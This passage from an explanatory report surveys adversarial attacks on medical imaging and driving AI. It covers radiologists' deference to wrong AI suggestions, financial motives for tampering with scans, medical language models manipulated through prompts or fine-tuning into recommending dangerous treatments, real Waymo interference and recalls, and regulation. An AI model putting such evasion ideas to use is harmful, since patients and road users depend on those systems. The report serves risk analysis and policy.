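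AlpaSafe was not tested under attack. Its information about the scene comes from Alpamayo's internal numbers, so an altered image that makes the planner miss a pedestrian could make the selector miss the pedestrian too. Both safeguards would then fail from the same cause. AlpaSafe's advantage is speed, since it takes 0.75 milliseconds per decision, while simulating a single path takes nearly two minutes.

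### When a clinician checks the answer

In medicine, a person usually makes the last check, and the answer they are checking may influence them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

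The drop affects how often a model's error becomes a wrong final reading. Suppose an AI system is wrong on 5% of scans and a hospital assumes that its radiologists miss a fifth of those errors. The hospital would expect a wrong final reading on 1% of scans. If the radiologists instead follow the wrong advice four times out of five, the rate is 4%. The experiment used a rating scale with several categories, so a wrong rating did not always mean a missed cancer. The bad suggestions were not adversarial, but someone who manipulated a model's answer could benefit from the same deference.

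*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes manipulated models that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A doctor or pharmacist might well catch either mistake, but the researchers warn that these models can write plausible justifications for wrong conclusions, which makes errors hard for non-experts to spot. The examples do not show how many clinicians would accept the advice.

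An attacker could also choose cases where review is least likely to help. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) points out that specialists often disagree about borderline scans. If an attacker alters only those scans, an expert who reviews the model's answer may see nothing wrong with it. Having clinicians record their own reading before they see the model's would make the review more independent, but it takes more of their time and does not resolve truly ambiguous cases.

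### Why someone would tamper with a scan

Finlayson and colleagues propose money as the main motive for fooling a medical algorithm. American insurers pay hospitals and doctors according to codes for diagnoses and treatments, and some providers choose whichever codes pay most. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. If insurers require an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they pay, a provider could profit from a scan that fools the algorithm.

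Drug trials offer another motive, because regulators increasingly accept medical images as evidence that a treatment works. The median cancer drug in one study had earned $1.67 billion about four years after approval, so a company could gain a great deal by slightly shifting an algorithm's tumour measurements.

A fraudster could submit another patient's scan instead of altering the real one, but an insurer might detect the swap. Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, or search previous claims for images of the same body. An adversarial perturbation leaves the identifying features in place, so the altered scan would pass both checks.

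*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, brought the argument to a wider audience. It focuses more on insurance claims than on images. According to Harvard Law School's summary, the article describes competing interests that could lead people to influence medical systems in "sometimes ethically ambiguous ways". The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of the article's authors worked, noted that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research.

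In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve claims. He thought attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely, and compared them to pacemaker hacks, which had been possible for more than a decade but few people had wanted to carry out. He was much more worried about problems such as dataset shift.

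He also expected legal and moral concerns to keep doctors from sending fake images, but thought that many would feel comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several. This kind of manipulation needs no gradients and is hard to distinguish from ordinary clinical judgement.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, notes that a doctor might change an input either to make a model err or to correct an error it would otherwise make. If the true diagnosis is uncertain, the two changes can look identical. Slee therefore objects to the *Science* article's proposal to store a hash of each image, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. He argues that using hashes this way would block useful workarounds and treat doctors as the only likely attackers, although insurers also have an interest in the result.

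The objection is stronger for billing codes than for scans. A doctor who disagrees with a model's reading of a scan should be able to overrule it openly, without changing any pixels. Hashes also can't reveal whether someone chose the most favourable of several genuine images.

### Simpler ways to cheat or cause a crash

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) challenges the medical scenario, arguing that someone who can alter a hospital's images without detection could probably change the patient's medical record more easily. The paper recommends that most companies rely on measures outside the model, such as restricting who can use it and having experts re-examine a random sample of its predictions.

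*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the same point about roads. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work from every angle and in any light. Self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs, because the wind blows some signs over.

These arguments are convincing about motive, because most criminals would prefer the easier method, but less so about how hard the technical attack is. The 2023 paper cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Attacks built on public weights have succeeded much more than 33% of the time against some specialised models, including the medical version of SAM.

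The same paper accepts that robust models are worth using despite their drawbacks when attackers can obtain the model itself, through data theft or by extracting it from software on a user's device. Open pathology encoders and driving models meet that condition because attackers can download them.

The simpler methods also have drawbacks for the attacker. If an attacker edits a medical record, the original scan remains as evidence of the change. A knocked-down stop sign endangers every driver and soon brings a repair crew. The 2018 paper acknowledges that a less noticeable attack could be easier to deny and remain in use for longer, but it found no convincing real case in which the change had to be invisible.

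### Attacks outside the laboratory

A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed malicious use of adversarial examples against a deployed driving or medical model. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the search could have missed cases and a successful attack might look like an ordinary model error.

Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on AI, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of such cases, and found that many were academic demonstrations or involved no malice. In network security, where attackers are active, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection.

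*Incident Report*, on the website AI Security Wire, claims that an AI system at a hospital trust in the east of England misclassified manipulated chest X-rays over about six weeks. The site is anonymous, and although it labels the incident "confirmed", it does not name the trust. The claim would need support from the trust or a regulator before it could count as evidence.

People deliberately interfere with driverless cars, but the documented methods are crude. In Denver in 2026, a man repeatedly trapped Waymo's driverless taxis with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* cites about 30 recorded incidents. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the cones work because the cars treat them as marking a no-go area.

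The cars arguably recognised the cones correctly, so better adversarial robustness would not have helped. Nobody reported an injury, and the cost was small. Tangermann puts the total at roughly $2,000, while Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, refers to cleaning costs of up to $2,000. The case supports the sceptics' view that someone who wants to disrupt these cars will start with whatever objects they have to hand.

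### Recalls without an attacker

Official recalls provide better evidence of how deployed systems fail. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because it made them more likely to hit gates, chains and similar barriers. These collisions happened even though Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. A thin chain may return only a few lidar points, which the software still has to interpret as an obstacle.

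In December 2025, Waymo recalled software in just over 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past stopped school buses while the buses' red lights were flashing. In an incident in Atlanta that led to a federal investigation, the car stopped and then drove around the bus. It had evidently detected the bus, so the error was in applying the traffic rule, and another distance sensor would not have corrected it.

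The recall notices attribute both faults to the automated driving software as a whole. Waymo has said it uses a foundation model in its driving system, but the notices do not establish whether that model caused either fault. A headline beside Stumpf's article mentions a later Waymo recall over how the cars respond to human instructions. That problem sounds closer to the language failures of driving VLAs, but the headline does not identify the component responsible.

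### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples". The article does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score.

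The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats many AI medical devices as high-risk but leaves approved road vehicles mostly to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider, and it recommends security tests such as feeding the software malformed inputs. These inputs can reveal crashes, but they are a poor substitute for testing with PGD. FDA guidance only makes recommendations, so it does not require manufacturers to run either test.

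UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and to test their protections before a vehicle is approved. It applies only in countries that have adopted it, and the United States has not. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets driving tests for situations such as another car cutting in. Neither regulation prescribes a test with adversarial images or patches.

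ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define safety requirements for an AI component and assemble evidence that the component meets them, but they largely choose the tests and thresholds themselves. Their choice can determine the result, because a fragile model looks robust when it is tested only against a weak attack.
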